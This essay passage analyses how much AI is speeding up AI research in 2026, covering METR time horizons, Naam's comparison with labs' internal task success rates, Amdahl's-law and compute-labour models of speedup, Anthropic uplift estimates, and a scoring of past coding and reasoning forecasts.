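Google's October safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's progress and quicker releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be right if AI shortens the debugging and testing before a release but has not yet sped up the underlying research. The safety report deserves more weight, though, because it was a formal assessment of risk, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview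 about the company's success.

### How reliable an agent has to be

Whether 46% is a good success rate depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task would take a researcher t hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes c hours. If the researcher has to do the whole task after a failure, delegating it takes c + (1 − p)t hours on average. That saves time when

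c < p × t

Delegating a three-hour task to an agent with a 46% success rate saves time on average if writing the instructions and checking the result take less than 83 minutes. At a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes. An agent that usually fails can therefore still save time for someone who can spot its failures quickly.

Fully automated research has no person to catch agents' failures, so agents would have to fail rarely or catch each other's failures. An uncaught error may spoil every later experiment that relies on it. Marcus objected to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview on these grounds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calling a 50% success rate a low bar and pointing out that nobody had data at 95% or 99%.

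METR's curve gives a rough idea of what such data might show. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight hours, the same curve puts its 95% horizon at about 80 minutes and its 99% horizon at 12 minutes. The 99% figure is little more than a guess, because it would depend on a few failures at short tasks, and badly written tasks could cause some of those failures.

### Naam's comparison

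In November 2026, Naam, a technology writer and investor, used the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the time horizons expected on METR's tasks at 80% success, then compared these with the 80% horizons on each company's own work. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons 111 and 114 times as long as the real ones.

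He also made a comparison using the best models available on 1 September, whose converted horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the horizon on the companies' own work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Redwood Research had earlier estimated that horizons on AI companies' own tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's.

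OpenAI's published success rates make Naam's 12 minutes plausible. In October they were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first band and 5.7 hours in the second, fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these rates gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The gap is smaller at 50% success, where a 40-hour benchmark horizon is about 18 times as long.

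Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He doesn't blame METR or the forecasters, who didn't have this data when they built their models. He thinks METR understands the problem and has been working to improve its benchmarks, most recently in Kinniment and colleagues' November update.

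### Objections to the comparison

The first of three objections in the addendum to Naam's essay is that ECI may be a poor measure to convert from. It covers mathematics and general knowledge as well as software, so the converted horizon may be too long for a model that is unusually good at mathematics. But the conversion would have to be off by five doublings to explain a 33-fold gap. METR's measurements also roughly support the smaller ratios. If the 33 is based on OpenAI's 12 minutes, the converted horizon was 6.6 hours, and a model with a working-week horizon at 50% success would be expected to manage seven to ten hours at 80%.

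The 26.7-hour figure seems less reliable. By the usual ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons, a model that succeeds at 80% of 26.7-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, far longer than the working week METR reportedly found in November. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably too high.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two labs. Naam uses almost no Anthropic data because Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" meant doing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Because of this definition, and because Claude supplied some of the ratings, nobody can convert the 26% figure into a time horizon.

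A lead for Anthropic wouldn't explain the gaps of 33 and 41, because each gap compares a company's models with that company's own work. But it would matter for forecasts. The AI Futures Project's November dates rely mainly on evidence from Anthropic, where agents may have been doing much more of the research than at OpenAI or Google.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR tries to include only tasks that somebody can do. But a researcher may ask an agent to try a new training trick that nobody could make work, and OpenAI's figures could count that as the agent's failure. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon could be almost zero.

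The human times may not be comparable either. METR's times come from people who were new to the task. OpenAI estimates how long a person would take, and if that person is a researcher who already knows the code, the same job would take much longer on METR's scale. Dividing the 33-fold gap by the contractors' factor of 5 to 18 would shrink it to between twofold and sevenfold. That is close to Redwood Research's estimate, although the factor comes from only a few coding jobs.

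### A lower line or a flatter one

A constant gap would delay automation without changing the trend. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is a delay of 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. A gap that keeps growing could delay automation by decades.

The table applies METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates for March and October. In the last row, a fifth of the tasks are impossible and the horizon is calculated for 80% success on the rest. The final column extends each trend to a working month of 167 hours.

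| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |
| 80% success, a fifth of tasks impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | autumn 2030 |

At 50% success, agents' time horizon was shorter on OpenAI's work than on METR's tasks but grew nearly as fast. The trend for OpenAI's work reaches a horizon of one working month nearly two years later than the benchmark trend. At 80% success, the horizon hardly moved, which is consistent with Naam's view. Both sides can therefore cite the same four success rates, depending on how reliable they think an agent has to be.

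The 80% row is very fragile, however, because OpenAI's two bands start at two hours and reaching 80% means extrapolating the curve down to 16 minutes. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes. A measure that more than doubles when agents get worse isn't a safe basis for a forecast of 2041. METR had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon fell when a researcher improved its record on easy tasks.

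The share of impossible tasks in the last row is made up, but if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, most of the apparent slowdown would disappear. All three rows also depend on the assumption that researchers gave agents similar work in March and October, which OpenAI doubts.

Naam has good evidence that agents are less capable at real research than benchmarks suggest. Agents that can do week-long benchmark tasks fail most half-day research tasks when left alone, so reading METR's chart as a measure of real work leads people to expect too much of them. The evidence that performance on real work is improving much more slowly is weaker, since it depends on the 80% horizon and on seven months of data at most. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing unassisted success rates for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. If agents already succeed at 90% of those, the 80% horizon is much longer than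 12 minutes, and the failures on longer tasks are due more to the tasks' length than to general unreliability.

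## How far research can speed up while humans are still needed

An agent that fails most half-day tasks when working alone can still save a researcher a lot of time, so AI may speed up research well before it can do research without people. The size of the speedup depends on the work that people still have to do.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, of which 90 go on coding and running experiments and ten on deciding what to try. AI then makes the coding and experiments ten times faster. They now take nine days, the deciding still takes ten, and the whole project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

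speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the ten days of deciding would remain, so this project could go at most ten times as fast. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the project's original time taken by the work AI does.

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about programs that run on several processors. Toner and colleagues borrow the name for a possible future in which AI writes code and runs experiments but can't come up with new research programmes, so progress stays manageable and people stay closely involved. With the formula, a sceptic can estimate how much AI will help without predicting when it will gain the ability it lacks.

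### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, everyone's hours are interchangeable, but labs employ specialists. A lab might have nine engineers and one person who chooses experiments, all fully busy. If the engineers become ten times faster but none can help choose experiments, the lab completes no more well-chosen experiments than before. It reaches the formula's 5.3-fold speedup only if about four engineers switch to choosing experiments and do it as well as their colleague.

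People also reorganise their work when part of it takes less time. A researcher who needs a week to set up an experiment has good reason to think hard about whether to run it, but one who needs only an hour can skip some of the thinking and try every option. Suppose that in the 100-day project, running a third more experiments cut the time spent deciding from ten days to four. The project would then take 16 days instead of 19.

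The most important omission is that p can rise. Anthropic expects human code review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. But the company already has an automated reviewer, so some of the reviewing has started to move into AI's share. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the ceiling to 20, and raising p to 0.99 increases the ceiling to 100.

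Toner and colleagues describe another future in which faster progress soon overcomes each remaining bottleneck, and AI multiplies the productivity of research by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which automation can set off explosive growth even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided that automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research.

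Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because people would spend most of their time setting directions, which is only a few per cent of the work. The formula supports a large one-time speedup, but not continued compounding. If setting directions was 5% of the work, research could go at most 20 times as fast. For the gains to keep compounding, people's share of the work would have to keep shrinking, or AI would have to help them set directions faster.

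### Labour and computing power

Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned computing power as an obstacle more often than any other resource. Whether a shortage of it would cancel out the benefit of faster researchers depends on whether computing power and researchers' work are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when a researcher thinks harder and picks out the one experiment in ten that is worth running. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as would happen if every idea needed its own long training run and extra ideas had to wait for computing power.

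Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing. If labs respond by using twice as much computing per researcher, σ is 1. If they increase it by more than that, σ is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes. If they increase it by less, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. In that case, a fixed supply of computing power caps the pace of research, no matter how much labour AI provides.

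In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all the computing power used for research, σ was about 2.6, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many frontier-size experiments that computing power could run, σ was close to zero, which makes the two strong complements.

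The estimates conflict because frontier models grew so much over the decade. If a lab's research computing and the size of a frontier training run both grow 100-fold, the lab has 100 times as much computing power but can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments, which is unsettled. Four companies also provide very little data for estimating a curve.

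In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes a position between the two, with σ equal to 1:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If researchers work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast, which is the speedup a lab would get from doing 90% of its work ten times faster.

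The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt finds either 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. A fourfold labour speedup would then make overall progress 2.1 times as fast with the higher exponent, or 1.3 times as fast with the lower one. The formula also has no ceiling, so it would be badly wrong for large speedups if labour and computing are complements. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

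Some delays would remain even with more labour or chips. If a new model takes six months and three of those are a training run, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

### Eight times the code

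Anthropic has published more than other companies about how much AI helps its own staff. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

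In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Forecasters have used this figure as an estimate of uplift. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, but thought it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

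Redwood Research lists several things that a "4x" speedup could mean. Greenblatt prefers to measure how much faster employees would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. At 4x, Anthropic would do as well without its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Estimating how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI can give a much higher number. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have spent four years on them, so the fixes were worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

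Greenblatt's own guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, and he thought employees who had considered the question carefully would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he believed the figure was 4x, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

Other surveys have produced lower estimates than Anthropic's. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial in which developers thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also found, in a review published in May, that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

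METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate uplift from the code figures instead, using

uplift = (βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster they now code, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other research work. When σ is zero, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the equation becomes the speedup formula. Then, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, they could never produce more than twice as much code, because the other work would take as long as before. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either people have changed how they do research or much of the new code has little value.

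If the code is as useful as before, Kwa's estimate of uplift hardly depends on σ. Uplift is 2.75x at a σ of 0.5, where researchers must be coding 23 times as fast but spending only 17% of their time on it, which leaves far more time for other work. It is 2.9x at a σ of 2, where they code less than five times as fast but spend 83% of their time on it. Data on how Anthropic's researchers spend their time would show which value of σ is closer to the truth.

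The usefulness of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for a factor of 1.8 and assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers his estimate to about 2x. Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's example is a tool METR staff built to visualise how the tasks in a project depend on each other. His central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents, excluding AI's help with other work. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

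### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

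METR's 1.9-fold estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in that analysis, and results from other analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

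METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace, because other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Tadepalli's objection about extra computing power for experiments also applies to this guess.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

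That judgement deserves some weight because METR took no payment from Anthropic and had criticised the company's survey evidence only months earlier. Greenblatt, also known for careful estimates of uplift, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's own estimates were also close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

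Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers' labour four to nine times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Sustaining the faster pace would take still more labour, because the easiest improvements are made first. Chan and colleagues note that chip design, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests that the uplift might now be about 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic staff report informally.

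The table puts four estimates of uplift into Greenblatt's formula, ignoring these diminishing returns.

| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55x | 1.2 times as fast |
| Kwa's estimate from code output | 2.5x | 1.4 times |
| Median in Anthropic's March poll | 4x | 1.8 times |
| Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12x | 2.9 times |

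The estimates cover different months and models, so some of the spread may be real improvement. METR's result fits the bottom half of the table better than the top. But Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be evidence for METR's view that AI caused it.

### A speedup with people still in charge

People were still choosing Anthropic's research directions throughout this period. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In April, Anthropic had said, in a passage that Kwa quotes, that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering and not in research judgement. If METR is even roughly right, AI can speed up research a good deal while it still lacks abilities that full automation would require. So even someone who doubts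 every predicted date for full automation can't assume that progress will continue at its old pace until then.

It is harder to tell whether the missing abilities cap the speedup. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a labour speedup of nearly four times. A fourfold speedup could mean that AI now does three quarters of the old work almost instantly, while people do the remaining quarter at their old pace. In that case, Anthropic has reached its ceiling, and better coding agents won't help. But AI could also be doing 95% of the work a little under five times as fast, which gives the same fourfold speedup but allows it to rise to as much as 20 times.

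At the ceiling, researchers would spend all their time on work that AI can't do, while in the other case they would spend only a fifth of their time on it and the rest on work that AI had made faster, such as directing agents and checking code. By recording how its researchers spend their time, Anthropic could therefore learn a lot about how much further its research can speed up. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

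AECI also covers only well-specified tasks. If improvement in models' ability to choose research problems hasn't sped up as much, the twofold speedup may not have brought full automation much closer.

AI progress could still be very fast even with humans permanently needed. If people always had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, AI could speed up their labour at most tenfold. By Greenblatt's formula, that tenfold speedup would make AI progress about 2.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

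## Forecasts of coding and reasoning progress, checked against results

As far as outsiders can tell, people still choose the research directions at every frontier lab, so it is too early to score forecasts of fully automated AI research. But forecasters have also made narrower predictions about coding and reasoning, and the target dates for many of those have passed.

### Which forecasts count

This section covers forecasts that give a date and a measurable outcome, such as a score on a named test by June 2022. It excludes claims like "AI will never really reason," which give neither.

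A forecast has to be classified by how the forecaster arrived at it. A professor who writes "2040" on a survey form may have extended a trend, thought of a missing ability or picked a round number. Unless the professor gave a reason, the method is unknown, and a cautious date alone is not evidence of bottleneck reasoning. A company's target for its own product belongs to neither method.

An error is "low" if AI did better than the forecaster expected or reached the predicted level sooner. A forecast for 2030 has already erred low if AI reaches the predicted level in 2026, but nobody can know that AI has fallen short until 2030 ends. A count made before the forecasts come due will therefore overstate the share of errors that are low.

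Most of the reasoning forecasts come from contests and panels. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level). He reviewed a later round in *AI forecasting two years in*. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have an answer so far. The institute also runs a standing panel of experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

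The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers on when AI will be able to do 32 particular tasks. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The newest reasoning forecast comes from *Think Fast* (2026), which tests how well models reason when they must answer without writing out any steps.

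| Forecast | Method | Made | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, extended from o3: 13-hour horizon in November 2026 | Trend | Spring 2025 | About 40 hours | Low |
| *AI 2027*'s pace of progress up to August 2026 | Scenario, partly based on trends | April 2025 | 70–90% of that pace | High |
| AI Digest survey: four coding and computer-use benchmarks, end of 2025 | Mixed | Around the end of 2024 | Two well above forecast, one close, one below | Mostly low |
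| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | Company target | October 2025 | Met, according to OpenAI | Not measurable |
| Cotra: 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | Trend, adjusted upwards | January 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Low |
| Steinhardt's contest: 12.7% on MATH, June 2022 | Mixed | August 2021 | 50.3% | Low |
| Steinhardt's contest: 57.1% on MMLU, June 2022 | Mixed | August 2021 | 67.5% | Low |
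| Steinhardt's own forecasts: MATH and MMLU, June 2023 | Trend, plus a list of likely improvements | July 2022 | 69.6% and 86.4% | Small, one each way |
| 2022 tournament: 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) for mathematics olympiad gold in 2025 | Mixed | 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | Low |
| AI Digest survey: 40% on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Mixed | Around the end of 2024 | 40.7% | Almost none |
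| AI Impacts: dates for 32 tasks | Unknown | 2022 | Dates one year earlier, on average, in the 2023 survey | A revision, not a result |
| Expert panel: 20% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Mixed | August–September 2025 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Low, but formally open |
| *Think Fast*: 30 minutes of reasoning without written steps by the end of the decade | Trend | Spring 2026 | Probably 15–40 minutes in September 2026 | Low |

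### METR's trend and Cotra's forecasts

In spring 2025 the obvious way to forecast coding ability was to extend METR's long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every 207 days. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the trend gives 3.9 hours for November 2025, 4.9 hours for February 2026 and 13 hours for November 2026. The best models had horizons of about 4.8 hours, 12 hours and 40 hours. METR changed its tasks during this period, which accounts for some of the gap. But even the bottom of the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, at 5.3 hours, was above the 4.9 hours that the trend gives for February 2026.

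Extrapolating from a shorter stretch of data would have been much more accurate. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days, and at that rate o3's horizon grows to about 37 hours by November 2026. A forecaster could therefore have extrapolated to nearly the right answer, but only by giving the recent data more weight than the whole record.

The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser also extended METR's trend. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. He didn't specify a success rate, so the forecast could count as early or late. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February at a 50% success rate, but the usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would put it at only two or three hours at 80%.

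In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon of any model was Opus 4.5's, at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of a figure below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon. That increase already amounted to more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected in the whole year.

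In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and relied more on the results behind it. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra found it hard to believe that, after ten more months of fast progress, agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

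That may turn out to be an overcorrection. A horizon of 40 hours in November, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 52 hours by the end of December, making the January forecast about one doubling too low and the March forecast about one doubling too high. The March error could be smaller than it looks, though, because METR's newer tasks include judgement tasks that models do badly on, while Cotra was guessing about tasks like the old ones.

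Cotra's forecasts for 2025, made a year earlier, had overestimated nearly every benchmark score, so Cotra doesn't always guess low. In January 2026 Cotra also extended a recent trend of 15.5 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index to forecast that the top score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra, available by early September, scored 166, almost exactly what that trend implied for its release date. Scores on the index had started rising faster well before January, so the trend Cotra used already included the faster pace.

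A single model can still jump well ahead of such a trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview gained about eight points on Anthropic's version of the index in two months, a gain that would normally have taken six. Its author had recently published an article about the future pace of progress and "completely failed to anticipate this". Nine days later, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

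### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, two each in game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored the forecasts in mid-August with help from two AI models.

AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks. Claude Fable finished the game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and several systems got full marks on every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AI could probably also write a simple story game from a one-paragraph request. Among the harder tasks, Cotra thought AI had met the publishable mathematics one "in spirit", although agents still struggled to write up their own results. Nobody had seen an AI organise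 a 100-guest wedding, and Cotra expected poor reliability and judgement to make that very hard.

Cotra had the impression that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than forecast. Five forecasts at 80% and five at 20% imply about five successes by the end of the year, so three or four by mid-August is roughly what a well-calibrated forecaster would expect, and the count alone doesn't show that progress beat the forecasts. Mathematics provides stronger evidence, because AI systems were far ahead of forecast there.

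### When a year's forecast came out right

The AI Digest survey is useful because some participants explained their answers. The median forecast for the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. On FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems, participants forecast 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (forecast 60%, result 72.6%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (forecast 88%, result 80.9%).

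The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the forecast was 62% and the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI read the participants' few dozen explanations and found that many had written in general terms about how hard the tasks were instead of extending the benchmark's existing trend. Others had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests. On SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high, some participants had argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of an S-curve.

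These participants had some advantages. They were forecasting only a year ahead, from recent scores, and most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media accounts for people interested in fast AI progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this group underestimated leading AI companies' revenue, forecasting $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey.

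### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made its predictions as a dated story, and its forecasters have graded them by comparing the pace of actual progress with the scenario's. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world would take 16 months to make 12 months of the scenario's progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated 65% in their first grading. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated about 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

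It is hard to tell how much of that rise was real. Between the two gradings, the forecasters removed some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and left out one about a Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look slower. They graded themselves, though they published their misses. The scenario's chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", described events well. In its chapter for mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which had not happened. The forecasters' largest numerical error was in how many Americans would name AI as a major public concern.

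The scenario overestimated the speed of progress. But its forecasters' own median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's, so progress at three quarters of the scenario's speed may be close to what they expected.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026, a reprint of an Engadget article). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

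Altman gave the target a date but no test that others could apply. OpenAI set the goal, built the system, defined "research intern" and judged the result. The announcement included plenty of data on agents' work but no pass mark. A stricter judge could have required unassisted success on most day-long tasks, and agents would have failed. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming a date in advance and describing real progress by then, but an outsider can't count the target as a correct forecast. Its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will have the same problem unless OpenAI publishes a test first.

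### Steinhardt's contest

When Steinhardt's contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they were so optimistic. On 30 June 2022, Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, about the score forecasters had expected three years later.

The forecasters would have been badly wrong about how soon a model would score 50% even if Google had published a day later, though the first year's forecast would have looked far better. The prizes were small, at about $80 per participant for each benchmark, and the contest's website limited how much uncertainty participants could express. But a group of experienced forecasters whom Steinhardt had paid separately, and who did not face that limit, made the same mistake. They had given only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50%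 even in 2026.

Forecasters had hardly any trend to extend, because MATH was new and few models had attempted it. With a score of 6.9% and no history, they had to guess how hard the problems were for a machine.

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. He looked at overall trends, then listed changes that could raise the MATH score and guessed the size of each. For example, combining several attempts by majority vote might add eight percentage points or more, and training on more mathematical text about five. He found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. Only the combined forecast on the prediction website Metaculus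 did better, by a small margin.

Paid forecasters on the contest's platform had put MMLU at 72.5% for the same date, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt had warned that the 72.5% forecast was too low, because combining two existing models' strengths would give about 74%. His list is close to bottleneck reasoning in reverse, since he looked for what was missing and found several improvements that people were already working on. The method did well on two benchmarks over one year. That is a small test, but he had written down his reasons beforehand and most of them held up.

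### The 2022 tournament and the olympiad

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and its subject experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. Across the four outcomes, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%.

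The experts look much better on these four questions. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities gives odds of about 65 to 1 in their favour. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but all of them depended on whether language models would improve faster than expected. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups almost equally accurate.

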